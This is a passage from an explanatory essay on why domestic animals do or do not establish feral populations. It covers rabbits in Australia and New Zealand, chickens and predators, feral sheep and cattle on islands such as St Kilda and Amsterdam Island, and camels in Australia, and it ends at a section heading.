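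Austin's rabbits had advantages besides their wild ancestry. He released them in sheep country and protected them as game, while forested mountains may have confined the rabbits around Sydney. He also gave rabbits to his neighbours, and colonists probably carried them well ahead of the natural spread, according to Rabbit Free Australia. The genetic results cannot separate the effect of wild ancestry from that of the other advantages.

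The pasture explanation is stronger in New Zealand. King attributes the limited spread of early domestic rabbits to a shortage of grassy farmland, and describes the wild rabbits of the late 1850s as following the sheep. Farming had changed the vegetation in ways that suited rabbits. A doe can produce 42 to 48 young a year on improved pasture with a long growing season, compared with about 23 where the season is short. Wild rabbits and good grass arrived within a few years of each other, so New Zealand's history fits either explanation.

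Evidence from Tasmania suggests that the animals themselves had changed. In 1869 its surveyor general, James Calder, remarked that as rabbits multiplied, their coats had shifted towards the grey of wild English rabbits. More grass would not turn domestic rabbits grey. Alves and colleagues sequenced two Tasmanian rabbits and found that both had domestic and mainland Australian ancestry, which supports Calder's observation, though two animals are a very small sample.

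Peacock and Abbott blame the failure of domestic rabbits on the Australian mainland on native predators, especially quolls, which are spotted marsupial carnivores. They collected accounts of quolls killing rabbits and poultry, and found that rabbits thrived on many Australian islands, nearly all of which lacked predators that run down their prey. Domestic rabbits on the mainland may also have been less wary than wild ones. But quolls cannot explain the long delay before rabbits spread in New Zealand, because none lived there. Native harrier hawks and weka, a flightless bird, killed many rabbits in New Zealand without slowing the invasion.

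The rabbit from Cattai does not fit the genetic explanation well, because it had the most wild British ancestry of any mainland rabbit in the study, yet its lineage apparently never spread. Alves and colleagues suggest that its ancestors may have arrived after Austin's rabbits had filled the surrounding country. That is possible, but it rests on one animal. Competition from established rabbits cannot explain why the early domestic rabbits failed to spread, because they had the mainland to themselves for seventy years.

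Wild ancestry probably made a large difference for rabbits on the Australian mainland, and changes to the land probably helped. Domestic rabbits differed from wild ones more in their ability to spread than in their ability to establish themselves. Some domestic populations lasted for decades, and domestic ancestry still dominates in the Sydney rabbits. Domestic genes also did not prevent a population with wild genes from succeeding, since more than half of the rabbits the Austins sent came from hutches.

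Before this work, Gering and colleagues classed Australia's rabbits as endoferal, or purely domestic in descent. That still describes the Sydney rabbits well, but the rabbits that spread across the continent are exoferal, with both wild and domestic ancestry, and by some definitions are hardly feral at all. Goats spread across a third of Australia without wild relatives to breed with, so domestication seems to have harmed their ability to survive in the wild less than it harmed rabbits'.

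## Recognising and escaping predators

Predators may have stopped domestic rabbits from spreading in Australia, as Peacock and Abbott argue, either because breeding had weakened the rabbits' defences or because the predators were dangerous enough to stop wild rabbits too. Chickens are a good species for telling these causes apart. They have gone feral on many islands but seldom on continents, except in towns, and people have also released their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, on a continent where it had never lived.

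### Five kinds of defence

An animal has to detect a predator before it can flee. It can also avoid meeting one by hiding or by roosting out of reach. Some animals warn or defend the rest of their group, and parents may protect their young. The table shows roughly which antipredator behaviours chickens inherit and which they learn.

| Defence | Mainly inherited | Mainly learned | Effect of domestication |
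|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alarm at a shape looming overhead | Which sights and sounds are harmless | Probably weaker |
| Flight | Running or flying for cover | Where the cover is | Weaker in heavy breeds |
| Hiding and roosting | Sleeping off the ground, nesting out of sight | Which perches and nest sites are safe | Largely intact |
| Group defence | Alarm calls and the response to them | Which animals deserve a call | Largely intact |
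| Protection of young | Sitting on eggs, attacking intruders | Which intruders to attack | Lost in many laying strains, which seldom sit |

Chicks crouch or run the first time something looms above them, so they do not have to meet a hawk to fear one, but they do have to learn what to ignore. In a thesis on group-raised and isolation-raised female chickens, one group scattered often and intensely at mild stimuli that did not make the others scatter. Such birds can still detect danger, but they would lose feeding time to false alarms.

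*When chickens go wild* (Nature News, 2016) describes unpublished research which found that domestic chickens have smaller brains for their body size than junglefowl, and weaker visual processing. The difference in relative brain size is hard to interpret, because breeders have made chickens much heavier, which would lower the ratio even if the brain had stayed the same size. The weaker visual processing is more of a concern, because feral chickens have to spot hawks.

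Breeding for production may also leave a bird less time to watch for danger. Schutz, Forkman and Jensen (2001), in *Domestication effects on foraging strategy, social behaviour and different fear responses*, compared junglefowl with a modern laying strain. They started from the theory that animals bred for high output spend less time on anything except feeding. A hen that seldom looks up would be easier for predators to catch outdoors, though she may lay more eggs in a shed.

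Tameness is a less reliable sign of weak defences. Beckman, Richey and Rosenthal (2022) write in *Behavioral responses of wild animals to anthropogenic change* that domestication always involves selection for tameness, which usually means less fear of people. An animal can lose its fear of people and still be afraid of foxes. Laying hens with outdoor access often avoid going outside, and researchers have attributed this partly to fear of predators.

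Some differences between wild and domestic animals may also be older than domestication. Beckman and colleagues cite a study in which zebras fled from people at greater distances than feral horses did. The study's explanation is that ancient people hunted zebras more intensively, so horses were easier to tame even before they were domesticated.

Studies of fish provide better measurements of how captivity harms animals after release, but these are counts of offspring, not of escapes from predators. Beckman and colleagues report that steelhead trout lose 40% of their reproductive output with each generation in captivity. If the loss continued at that rate, the fish would have about 22% of their original output after three generations (0.6³ = 0.216). Captive-born Atlantic salmon produced 55% as many offspring as wild ones. Predation may explain some of the shortfall, but so may poor feeding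 or failure to win mates.

### Farm hens on a Scottish island

The best evidence that farm chickens keep their hiding behaviour comes from a population of domestic fowl that researchers established on an uninhabited island off Scotland in spring 1975. *Observations on the reproductive behaviour of domestic fowl in the wild* (Duncan, Savory and Wood-Gush, 1978) compared how these birds nested and incubated their eggs with the behaviour of farm hens and wild species.

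The hens nested secretively. Often the first sign that a hen had a nest was her absence from the flock. She walked to it by a roundabout route, sometimes doubling back, and stayed for an hour or two when she laid. She seldom called before laying, and the observers never heard the cackle that penned hens give afterwards. Junglefowl hens are similarly secretive, sitting tight on their eggs and creeping off quietly if forced to leave.

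Hens in a shed gain nothing by hiding their nests, so the habit had probably survived generations in which it brought no benefit. The island hens may not have changed at all, and may simply have had cover to hide in, which a pen does not offer. The researchers also kept a group in pens, and comparing its nesting with that of the island birds would have helped to settle whether the island hens had changed.

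Hens can hide a nest more easily from crows or gulls than from a fox, which can find a sitting hen by smell. The Scottish birds show that domestic hens can nest unaided, but they are therefore weak evidence of how the same hens would fare on the mainland.

### Fowl and cats on North West Island

In 1965 the animal behaviourist Glen McBride and a small team counted about 1,500 feral fowl and 250 feral cats on North West Island, Queensland, according to the Rare Breeds Trust of Australia's *North West Island Feral Fowl*. The birds roosted in trees and nested among tangled fig and *Pisonia* roots.

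McBride's team moved some of the fowl to large outdoor pens in a eucalypt forest to watch them more closely. These hens were far noisier than the Scottish ones. A hen about to lay called and left the flock, and a cock joined her and led her to possible nest sites. After laying she cackled, which brought a cock to escort her back. The cackle resembled an alarm call, but the other hens ignored it. Such a loud routine is risky if it attracts predators, but it means that a hen seldom walks alone.

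In Stokes's study of red junglefowl, about half the hens with broods acquired a cock that helped to feed the chicks. The cock was usually farther from the chicks than the hen was while the family foraged, which may have put him in a better position to notice a predator. Domestic hens also defend their chicks fiercely, according to the Wildwood Trust's *Gallus gallus domesticus*.

North West Island had six fowl for every cat, so chickens can evidently sustain a population alongside some mammalian predators. But large numbers of seabirds also nest there, and many of the cats may have fed on them. Cats mostly take small prey, so adult fowl roosting in trees were probably fairly safe, but their chicks were not. The Rare Breeds Trust of Australia suggests the birds may have arrived with British settlers in 1788 and bred in isolation for over 200 years. That date is uncertain, and the Trust has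 an interest in the breed's heritage value.

### Why chickens do well on islands

Hawaii is close to a natural experiment on how predators affect feral chickens. Polynesian settlers brought chickens there about 1,000 years ago, and by 1778 the birds moved freely between villages and forest. European and American settlers later imported mongooses, which hunt on the ground by day. Nature News reports that the Polynesian chickens nearly disappeared everywhere except Kauai and neighbouring Niihau, where nobody introduced mongooses.

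Settlers also cleared land and brought in animals other than mongooses. On Kauai, residents say that chicken numbers surged after hurricanes in 1982 and 1992 blew domestic birds out of back yards and into the forest. Kauai's feral chickens also carry junglefowl gene variants linked to sitting on eggs, so they may protect their eggs better than a purely domestic flock would.

Feral chickens can live alongside mongooses. Oahu has mongooses, yet it has so many feral chickens that the authorities have culled some. The Nature Conservancy's *When Domestic Birds Go Wild* describes feral chickens as ubiquitous on Hawaiian and Caribbean islands, and settlers took mongooses to many of the Caribbean ones. Many of these chickens live in or near towns, where people provide food and some predators are scarce.

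Even on Kauai, most of the chickens in Kokee State Park stay near the car parks and picnic areas, where visitors feed them. When someone chases them, they can escape into a densely overgrown ravine 300 metres deep. These birds depend on handouts but have kept an escape response that would also be useful without feeding. They are less safe from hunters, who use night-vision goggles to shoot them at their roosts.

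The *Feral chicken management plan* (2025) from Bermuda's Department of Environment & Natural Resources also states that the island's feral chickens breed so fast, and have so few predators, that their numbers will keep growing exponentially. A shortage of food or nesting space would eventually stop that growth, but it probably is exponential at first.

A hen's nest is exposed for a long time. If she lays ten eggs at one a day and then sits for 21 days, her nest is on or near the ground for about a month. The chance that it survives 30 days is

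nest survival = (1 − daily chance of loss)^30

If the daily risk of losing a nest is 2%, 55% of nests survive, and if it is 5%, only 21% do. A predator that finds the nest may also kill the hen, and the population then loses her later broods. Newly hatched chicks cannot fly up to a roost, so they spend their first nights on the ground beneath the hen.

Hunger makes chicks easier to catch. Roberts reports that predators are usually the final cause of death for chicks and young birds among scavenging village chickens. But weaker chicks starve when many compete for the same scraps, and far more survive if they get first access to household refuse with added protein. Plentiful insects and fruit on warm islands may therefore help feral chickens both by preventing starvation and by making chicks harder to catch. Researchers who counted only predator kills would attribute all of this benefit to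 the lack of predators.

### Junglefowl in Georgia

In the 1960s, wildlife managers in the American state of Georgia released red junglefowl for hunting. The Nature Conservancy reports that the birds never became established in wild habitats but did colonise the parks and back yards of the town of Fitzgerald, where about 900 live today. They are not farm chickens, and the article describes them as one of the few remaining populations of pure red junglefowl.

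Farm breeding therefore cannot explain why the junglefowl failed outside the town. Captive rearing might explain it if the managers raised the released birds in pens. Junglefowl live alongside many predators in Asian forests, so Georgia's winters or vegetation may have made it harder for them to find food and cover. Whatever the reason, feral chickens do no worse on the American mainland than their wild ancestor did.

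Other members of the pheasant family usually fail as well. The ring-necked pheasant lives wild across much of North America and Europe, but most pheasant species do not persist when people introduce them to new habitats. Peafowl form small flocks near parks and gardens in England, Australia and California, but many of these flocks eventually disappear. Peafowl do seem firmly established in New Zealand, which has no native land mammals that hunt birds.

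### Turkeys, partridges and the effect of upbringing

Wild turkeys provide clear evidence that young birds have to learn some of their defences. American wildlife agencies first tried to restore the species by releasing wild turkeys raised in hatcheries, but these birds could not cope with predators, hunters and cold weather. Restoration succeeded only when the agencies began trapping wild birds and releasing them elsewhere. Hatchery birds may also have changed genetically over a few generations, but most of the difference probably came from growing up without a mother.

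Of 520 captive-reared English partridges that researchers released at two sites in autumn, about 10% survived to the following spring. Predators, mainly foxes and birds of prey, caused 82% of the losses at one site and 55% at the other. More birds survived where gamekeepers controlled predators. Of the hens that reached the breeding season, 30% of the released birds and 44% of the wild ones survived it, but too few birds remained to tell whether this difference was real.

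These losses reduce the number of founders. If only a tenth of a group lives long enough to breed, a release of 60 birds has the same chance of success as a release of six experienced birds. An escaped domestic flock suffers these losses even if its breed has kept every inherited defence. The survivors' young grow up with a mother who has learned to avoid predators, so a feral population may become much safer after its first generation.

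Domestic turkeys are also handicapped by their weight, and the broad-breasted strains cannot mate unaided. Evidence that older strains have gone feral is limited. Göttert and Perry date the feral turkeys of Hawke's Bay to the 1860s, but a writer for The Nature Conservancy knew only of anecdotal suggestions that New Zealand's turkeys descend from domestic birds, and found no published research on the question.

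### Ducks and geese

Ducks and geese, unlike chickens, can take refuge on water. They can sleep on it and nest on islands that foxes seldom reach, so they can find safe places even in the middle of a continent. Domestic ducks live on city ponds across the United States. Most are the same species as the wild mallard and breed with it freely, so many pond ducks are part wild. Their success is therefore poor evidence of how well a purely domestic duck could survive. Muscovy ducks and domestic varieties of greylag and swan geese also often live free, though people protect and feed many of them in city parks.

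The greylag geese of south-west Scotland show how much nesting on islands can help birds avoid predators, but they are not evidence about the effects of domestication. Although they are called feral, *Breeding biology of feral Greylag Geese in south-west Scotland* (Young) traces them to eggs and goslings that Lord William Percy took from the native wild colony on South Uist in about 1930. By 1971 there were over 1,000. The geese preferred to nest on wooded islands, and Young found no significant natural predation. Domestic geese are heavier and fly poorly, so they would probably find it harder to reach such islands and to escape from a fox on land.

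### Goats, sheep and dingoes

Goats differ from sheep in ways that should help them against dogs. They climb better and head for rocks and cliffs, where dogs have trouble following. A goat kid lies hidden for its first days while its mother feeds nearby, whereas a lamb follows the ewe almost from birth and is in the open whenever she is. Sheep bunch together and run, which confuses some predators but lets a dog that catches up kill several at once.

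These defences are not enough on a small island. In the 1990s managers released dingoes on Townshend Island, off the Queensland coast, to get rid of its feral goats. The dingoes killed nearly all of them within a few years, and people have since cleared the island of goats. The goats had nowhere to escape the dingoes, which had few other large animals to hunt.

On the mainland dingoes can also hunt kangaroos and rabbits, so they may leave goats on a cliff alone. But this other prey can also keep dingoes numerous enough to go on killing the last few goats, whereas on an island the predators go hungry as goats become rare.

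The distribution of goats in Australia suggests that dingoes matter there too. Goats are rare in the Northern Territory, where dingoes are widespread. They are most common in western New South Wales, which had an estimated 4.9 million in 2020. That region lies behind the Dingo Fence, which is more than 5,000 kilometres long and protects the sheep country of the south-east. Graziers there have also shot and poisoned dingoes, and goats have benefited. They also dug the tanks and bores that goats drink from, so the distribution alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to dingoes and how much to water.

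Fast breeding may protect goats as much as agility does. In the earlier example of an Allee effect, a flock that would grow by 20% a year without dogs needed at least 50 sheep to withstand dogs that killed ten a year. Goats often have twins and can breed more than once a year. A herd that would grow by 40% a year without dogs would need only 25 goats to withstand the same losses, even if goats were no better than sheep at escaping.

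Feral goats number in the millions in parts of Australia where dingoes are scarce, but sheep rarely establish feral flocks there. The scarcity of dingoes cannot explain this difference, since the dingo fence protects both species. Foxes, eagles and feral pigs remain inside the fence and take both lambs and kids, though kids may be safer because their mothers hide them. An unshorn fleece also burdens stray ewes. Feral sheep have done much better on islands with few or no predators.

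### Donkeys and pumas

Donkeys rely less on running away. An adult will chase, kick and bite a dog, and some farmers keep donkeys with their sheep to drive off dogs and coyotes. Feral donkeys in North American deserts also live with pumas, which hunt by ambush and kill mostly foals. Water sources can be dangerous because donkeys have to return to them and thick vegetation nearby gives pumas cover.

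The growth-rate formula explains how a donkey population can withstand this. In the hypothetical herd, 92% of adult females survived each year, and each had 0.35 daughters, of which 70% reached breeding age. If adult survival stayed the same, the share of daughters needed to hold the population steady would be

(1 − 0.92) ÷ 0.35 = 0.23

or 23%. Pumas could therefore kill two of every three foals that would otherwise have reached breeding age, and the herd would still just replace itself. It would shrink if adult survival fell below 76%, even with all of those foals alive. A predator that takes mainly foals is therefore much less dangerous to donkeys than one that can regularly kill adults.

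Retained defences seem to matter most in large animals such as donkeys, whose adults can fight off many predators. Chickens have kept enough of their ancestors' behaviour to roost, hide their nests and raise chicks, and a population on North West Island did so alongside cats. But wild junglefowl failed to establish themselves in Georgia, which suggests that on most continents even chickens with all their original defences would need to live in towns. Goats are an intermediate case, because their climbing and fast breeding let them live alongside some dingoes, but they have become most numerous where people keep dingoes out.

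## Feral sheep and cattle on islands without predators

Islands without dogs, foxes or dingoes can help show why sheep and cattle so rarely go feral on continents. If ordinary farm breeds persist there, predators are probably the main obstacle on the mainland. If only old, hardy breeds persist, breeding matters as well. The comparison is imperfect because remote islands differ from continents in other ways too. Many have no competing grazers, the sea keeps their winters mild, and owners need a boat to retrieve their animals.

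### Soay sheep on St Kilda

Soay sheep are named after Soay, a 99-hectare island in the St Kilda group. They probably arrived 3,000 to 4,000 years ago, according to the National Trust for Scotland's *Soay sheep* page. In *St Kilda sheep review underway* (2026), the Trust, which manages St Kilda, also describes them as free of genes from modern breeds. Their ancestry is still somewhat mixed, according to *Inbreeding depression by environment interactions in a free-living mammal population*, which reports a nineteenth-century cross with the Dunface, another Scottish breed.

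People moved 107 sheep from Soay to the main island, Hirta, after the last islanders left it in 1930. *T-helper cell phenotypes are repeatable, positively correlated, and associated with helminth infection* dates the move to 1934, and *Ageing in a variable habitat* dates it to 1932. Nobody has managed the flock since. An adult ewe weighs about 24 kilograms, roughly a third as much as most modern farm sheep.

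Hirta has no sheep predators and no other large grazers, so food limits the flock. Researchers have counted the sheep in most years since 1952. The total has fluctuated between about 600 and 2,000, according to *The Population Growth Consequences of Variation in Individual Heterozygosity*, and more recently between about 1,300 and 2,100. In the worst winters, up to 70% of the sheep die.

The Soay sheep population on St Kilda grows and then crashes, unlike the red deer population on the Scottish island of Rum. The St Kilda Soay Sheep Project's *History* page attributes the difference to the ewes, nearly all of which conceive every year however crowded the island is. The flock can therefore grow in a single spring beyond what the grass will support through the following winter. A crash is more likely if the weather is bad and the flock contains many lambs and rams. The sheep die of malnutrition,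 which gut parasites make worse.

### Why the flock recovers

Lambs and rams are also the sheep most likely to die in a crash. *Correlates of early reproduction and apparent fitness consequences in male Soay sheep* explains that rams enter the winter in poor condition after weeks of competing for mates, so the survivors are mostly ewes. This speeds the recovery, because a few rams can father all the lambs.

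Suppose that a winter reduces 2,000 sheep to 600 and that three-quarters of the survivors are ewes old enough to breed. About 13% of Soay litters are twins, so 450 ewes would bear about 510 lambs. If four in five lambs survived, as Pilkington, Bal and colleagues (2024) report for 2023 in *St. Kilda Soay Sheep Project*, there would be about 1,000 sheep by August. If only half the survivors were breeding ewes, there would be about 870.

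During the study, the share of lambs that died in their first year has ranged from 21% to 98%. In a year when almost all lambs die, the second term of the growth-rate formula falls nearly to zero and the flock shrinks to its surviving adults. One such year does little lasting harm, because a mature ewe can live up to 16 years and breed again the following spring.

Predators would make the same winters far more dangerous. In the earlier example of an Allee effect, wild dogs that killed ten sheep a year wiped out any flock of fewer than 50. A winter that killed 70% of a flock of 150 would leave 45, and the dogs would gradually kill the rest. On Hirta, the survivors of a crash have more grass each and no predators. The Kimberley flock lived among dingoes, which may have kept it from recovering after droughts it could otherwise have survived.

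Hirta can now feed more sheep than it used to. *Unpacking multi-trophic herbivore-grass-endophyte interactions* reports that crashes used to follow summers with about 1,200 sheep or more. But the island had 1,700 in 2022, and after a winter of moderate losses the count in August 2023 was 1,854. Pilkington and colleagues used satellite images to measure summer plant growth and compared it with the flock's winter losses. Winters have become windier, which harms the sheep, but warmer summers now produce more food. This fits the idea that food, rather than a defect of the breed, determines the size of the flock.

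The flock's persistence is weak evidence of its members' welfare. STV News' *Rare sheep 'starving to death' on St Kilda* reports that about 600 sheep, or 35% of the adults, starve on Hirta each winter. The percentage looks too high, since 600 is 35% of about 1,700, the size of the whole flock in 2022, including lambs. Still, two vets who campaign on the issue estimate that deaths seldom fall below 400 a year, according to BBC News' *New call to stop rare sheep breed 'starving to death'*.

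Webb (2026), in *Vets raise legal question and call for review over island sheep treatment*, reports that the Scottish government classes the sheep as wild animals, like deer, while critics in parliament call them "clearly feral". The critics are right by the definition used here, since the sheep descend from domestic stock. But if people began feeding the flock every winter, it would no longer be evidence of what sheep can do without care.

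### Other breeds and New Zealand's feral flocks

The flock on Boreray, an almost inaccessible island more than four miles from Hirta, is a better guide than the Soays to how later breeds would fare. These sheep descend from a flock that the islanders kept for meat and wool, and they have lived unmanaged since the evacuation. Ewes weigh about 30 kilograms, a little more than Soays.

Storms drove the residents off Hog Island, Virginia, in the 1930s and 1940s, and some of their sheep stayed behind and went feral. These sheep probably had Merino ancestors. Together with the pure Merinos of Santa Cruz Island, they are strong evidence that sheep need not be a primitive breed to live in the wild. Primitive breeds may still do better, but the size of any advantage is unknown because nobody has released Soays and Merinos side by side.

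Populations can fail even on islands without predators, as they repeatedly did on Auckland Island. People have also wiped out flocks that were doing well. On Lítla Dímun in the Faroe Islands, small black sheep, probably descended from the earliest sheep in northern Europe, lived wild until hunters shot the last of them in the 1860s.

New Zealand is a much larger test case. Its two main islands have mountains, forests and cold winters, but no native land mammals that hunt sheep. Feral flocks were widespread there in the nineteenth century but almost unknown on the Australian mainland, which has dingoes. Both countries had many farm sheep, including Merinos, so the contrast fits the idea that predators are the main obstacle to feral flocks.

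Feral sheep on New Zealand's main islands later declined to the eight flocks that Page and colleagues counted. Much of the decline was probably due to people, who shot or mustered the sheep and turned the land they lived on into farms. Stray sheep seldom included a ram, so they could not easily replace the lost flocks. The sheep were also not entirely free of predators, since New Zealand has stray dogs and feral pigs, which eat lambs.

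### Five cattle on Amsterdam Island

Amsterdam Island is a volcanic island of 55 square kilometres in the southern Indian Ocean. In 1871 a farmer named Heurtin brought five cattle there from La Réunion and abandoned them, perhaps after only a few months. By the early 1950s their descendants numbered about 2,000. The herd grew by an average of nearly 8% a year, though it probably grew much faster at first and then slowed as it filled the island.

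Disease then cut the herd sharply. In *Rapid Dwarfing of an Insular Mammal*, Rozzi and Lomolino (2017) date the outbreak to 1951 and leave its cause open. In *Genomic Reconstruction of the Successful Establishment of a Feralized Bovine Population*, Gautier, Micol and colleagues (2024) date it to 1953 and suspect paratuberculosis, a gut infection. The herd was back to about 2,000 by 1988, even though people at the island's research station had been killing 50 to 80 cattle a year, mainly males, for meat. Managers then began culling to protect native plants and albatrosses, and the authorities had the last cattle killed in 2010.

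Gautier and colleagues studied DNA from 18 of the cattle, sampled in 1992 and 2006. They estimated the herd's past effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate. Some 22 generations earlier, it had fallen to about five, which agrees with the historical record.

On average, both copies of about a third of each animal's genome came from the same ancestor, a sign of heavy inbreeding. Yet the herd had slightly more genetic diversity than modern Jerseys or Holsteins, because its founders had mixed ancestry and it grew so quickly that it lost little of their variation. The inbreeding dated mostly from the first few generations and did not increase afterwards.

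About 73% of the herd's ancestry was European, closest to the Jersey breed, and the rest came from zebu, the humped cattle of the tropics. To find out whether this ancestry suited the island, Gautier and colleagues looked at how gene variants change with climate across 32 cattle populations. They calculated how poorly the variants typical of each breed's home region would match the climate of Amsterdam Island, a measure known as genetic offset. Jersey cattle had the lowest offset, Guernsey and Normandy cattle had offsets 13% and 20% higher, and zebu and African cattle from hot regions had the highest. They conclude that the founders' European ancestry had largely prepared them for the island's climate.

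Climate plausibly contributed to the herd's success, but the study cannot show how much. It covers one successful herd and no failed ones, and the founders' zebu ancestry came from the group that the method rates as the worst climate match. A good climate match also does not explain why Jersey-like cattle rarely go feral in Jersey or Brittany, where the match is even better. On Amsterdam Island, nothing hunted the cattle, and nobody came to collect them after Heurtin left.

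Researchers also disagree about whether the cattle evolved a smaller size on the island. Rozzi and Lomolino estimate that they shrank to about three-quarters of their ancestors' size in 117 years. They used the average of four French breeds as the starting size and ruled out zebu ancestry because none of the cattle looked like zebu. However, DNA shows that the cattle do have zebu ancestry. Gautier and colleagues predicted height from 105 gene variants, and the feral cattle fell between Jerseys and Indian Ocean zebu, which are both small. The cattle were probably already small when they arrived, which would have helped them survive seasons when food was short.

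### The herd on Swona

Swona is an island of about 110 hectares in Orkney, north of the Scottish mainland. When its last residents moved away in 1974, they left behind eight Shorthorn–Aberdeen Angus cross cows and one Aberdeen Angus bull. The herd has since lived on grass and, as Hall and Moore (2011) describe, seaweed. Flyn reports in *When they left this Scottish island 50 years ago* that the herd has survived the winters without extra food.

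By 1999 the Swona herd had varied between 14 and 33 animals, according to Farmers Weekly's *Island cattle evolve into new breed* (1999). Irish Farmers Journal's *How Swona cattle came to rule an island* describes a herd of 16, including two calves, after a winter in which five animals died, about a quarter of those that had entered it. Nobody cares for the cattle, but they still benefit somewhat from people because they shelter in the abandoned buildings.

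The table compares the feral populations on four islands at their largest reported size.

| Population | Founders | Largest reported number | Land | Animals per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soay sheep, Hirta | 107, in 1932 or 1934 | About 2,100 | 6.4 km² | 330 |
| Merino sheep, Santa Cruz | Unknown | About 21,000 | 220 km² | 95 |
| Cattle, Amsterdam Island | 5, in 1871 | About 2,000 | 55 km² | 36 |
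| Cattle, Swona | 9, in 1974 | About 35 | 1.1 km² | 32 |

Swona supported nearly as many cattle per square kilometre as Amsterdam Island, so its herd is small because the island is small. The Irish Farmers Journal calls the herd's extinction inevitable. A herd of 16 that has stopped growing will usually die out by chance much sooner than a herd of 2,000. One disease outbreak like the one on Amsterdam Island could kill every animal on Swona.

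### Cattle that live among predators

Cattle have also gone feral on continents, which fits the predator explanation less well. The ancestors of longhorns lived free in the Americas alongside wolves and pumas, and unmanaged cattle live in parts of northern Australia where dingoes are common. Some Australian cattle that look feral are unbranded animals that graziers have not yet mustered, but others live where graziers cannot muster them.

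Size probably accounts for much of the difference between cattle and sheep. A dingo can kill a ewe almost as easily as a lamb, but a grown cow is usually too large for it. Cows of many breeds also have horns, and cows charge dogs that approach their calves. Like the donkeys that live with pumas, cattle can therefore lose many of their young and still keep up their numbers. If 92% of cows survive each year and each has 0.4 daughters a year, only a fifth of the daughters need to reach breeding age to maintain the herd. In the hypothetical flock among predators, fewer adults survived, so half of the ewe lambs needed to reach breeding age, but only 30% did. Wolves are more dangerous to cattle than dingoes are because they can kill adults, and the longhorns' ancestors probably needed their long horns and the protection of the herd.

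Some feral cattle herds on continents live where large predators have disappeared, so they don't show how predators affect feral populations. Wolves had already disappeared from Doñana National Park, in south-west Spain, by 1989, when its herd numbered 191, at about three animals per square kilometre. Hong Kong's roughly 1,000 feral cattle live in and around a city where no large predators remain.

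### Owners who want their animals back

Cattle would probably be feral in more places if people did not round them up. A stray cow is valuable enough for a farmer to spend a day searching for it, unlike a stray cat or pigeon. Owners can keep a herd from establishing itself without catching every animal. A herd that would otherwise grow by 20% a year shrinks if people remove more than about 17% of it annually. If such a herd started with 200 animals and riders caught half of it each year, about one animal would be left after ten years.

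Swona's cattle became feral partly because attempts to recapture them failed. The owners' family planned to gather them once a year and sell the young. In one early attempt they drove about 35 cattle into a roofless house, and a vet sedated nine of the males. Moving a single animal to the boat took six men on two ropes. Nearly all the cattle that reached the neighbouring island of South Ronaldsay died. The vet thought they died mainly of pneumonia, because of stress and a lack of immunity to mainland diseases. The remaining cattle were not worth the danger and expense of catching them, so the family left them alone.

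If the feral cattle of Amsterdam Island and Swona had lived on a mainland farm near a road and a cattle yard, their owners would probably have sold them. Remote islands therefore protect feral cattle from recapture as well as from predators, and the two effects cannot be separated in these herds. Ranchers took American longhorns back into domestication when recapture became worthwhile.

Recapture limits feral populations most in species that breed slowly. Graziers in Australia muster feral goats for meat, but a herd that would otherwise grow by 40% a year can lose about 29% of its animals each year without shrinking. Donkeys breed slowly, yet they have gone feral in many places because motor vehicles made them worth less than they cost to keep.

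The animals' value to farmers is a weaker explanation for sheep. Australian farmers muster strays, which keeps those sheep from founding feral flocks. But many strays are never caught, and the sheep released in the Kimberley dwindled over 40 years without any reported effort to recover them.

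## Camels, water buffalo and banteng in Australia

Camels, water buffalo and banteng all breed more slowly than sheep, yet all three have established feral populations on the Australian mainland, where sheep usually fail to. Camels roam about 3.3 million square kilometres of desert and dry scrub, and buffalo live across much of the tropical north, but banteng, a kind of Asian cattle, have never left one peninsula of 2,200 square kilometres. Adults of all three are too big for dingoes to prey on, so predation cannot explain the difference in their ranges.

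### Pack animals without work

Colonists wanted camels for country where horses tired quickly. Williams (2025) reports in *Feral camels are overrunning Australia. What to do about it is complicated* that the first arrived from the Canary Islands in 1840 and that others followed from Arabia, Afghanistan and British India. Between 10,000 and 20,000 had been imported by 1907, according to the pest-management site PestSmart.

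Camels carried supplies for miners and for the crews who built railways and telegraph lines, until motor vehicles and trains took over the work. Owners then released their camels. About 5,000 were released between 1920 and 1941, according to Pople and McLeod in *Demography of feral camels in central Australia*, while Williams says up to 10,000. With thousands of founders, the population was unlikely to die out by chance. Camels had also worked all over the interior, so they were already widespread when released.

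The American Southwest received far fewer camels than Australia. The US Army imported several dozen for desert transport in the 1850s, and traders brought in more. Some lived wild for decades after their owners abandoned them, but they had died out by the early twentieth century. People shot some of them, so their failure is poor evidence that the desert was unsuitable.

A camel can go for weeks without drinking if it eats enough moist plants, and an adult can then drink about 190 litres in a day. Ninti One's *Managing the impacts of feral camels across remote Australia* (2013), the final report of a government-funded control project, reports that camels with satellite collars ranged over 159,000 square kilometres of the Simpson Desert in 21 months. By contrast, goats in dry parts of New South Wales seldom feed more than four kilometres from water.

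Drought still kills camels. As waterholes dry up, herds crowd around the remaining ones, and some animals get stuck there and die. Thirsty camels also break pipes and troughs on cattle stations to get water, and it is unclear how many would survive a severe drought without that supply.

### A slow breeder that rarely dies

Pople and McLeod based their growth model on a study of camels in a large enclosure in central Australia. They assumed that females first calve at five and then have a calf about every 20 months. In the enclosure 29% of newborns soon died, but 96% of camels over a year old survived each year. Half of all calves are female, so an adult has about 0.30 daughters a year, of which about 60% live to the age of five. The formula used earlier for donkeys gives

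annual growth rate = 0.96 + (0.30 × 0.60) = 1.14

if females bred at one year old. Because camels wait until five, the rate is closer to 1.08.

Pople and McLeod fitted several growth curves to five estimates of the Northern Territory's camel population from 1966 to 2001. Steady growth of 8% a year, which doubles a population every nine years, fitted best. They found little sign that crowding was slowing population growth, but five estimates are too few to rule it out.

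This growth depends far more on adult survival than on births. In Pople and McLeod's model, the population would stop growing if adult survival fell from 96% to about 88%, which would mean three times as many adult deaths. Managers would have to sterilise at least 70% of mature females to get the same result. Dingoes may kill some calves, but Australia's deserts have no predator that regularly kills adult camels.

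Ninti One reports that researchers used teeth to find the ages of 219 camels shot in the Simpson Desert in 2010. Very few females were over ten, and the oldest was 17. If 96% of adults survived each year and the population grew by 8%, more than half of the females aged six or over should have been older than ten. Camels there may have died younger than those in the enclosure, or earlier droughts and culls may have removed the older females.

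Growth also seems to have been slower at first. If 5,000 camels had increased by 8% a year from 1930, there would have been about 80,000 by 1966. Tom McKnight, a geographer who interviewed landholders that year, estimated only 15,000 to 20,000. Interviews probably missed many camels, and Pople and McLeod think his figure for the Northern Territory was too low. But for growth to have been that fast, he would have had to miss about three-quarters of the national population, so many of the released animals probably died or left few young.

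### Why the estimates differ so much

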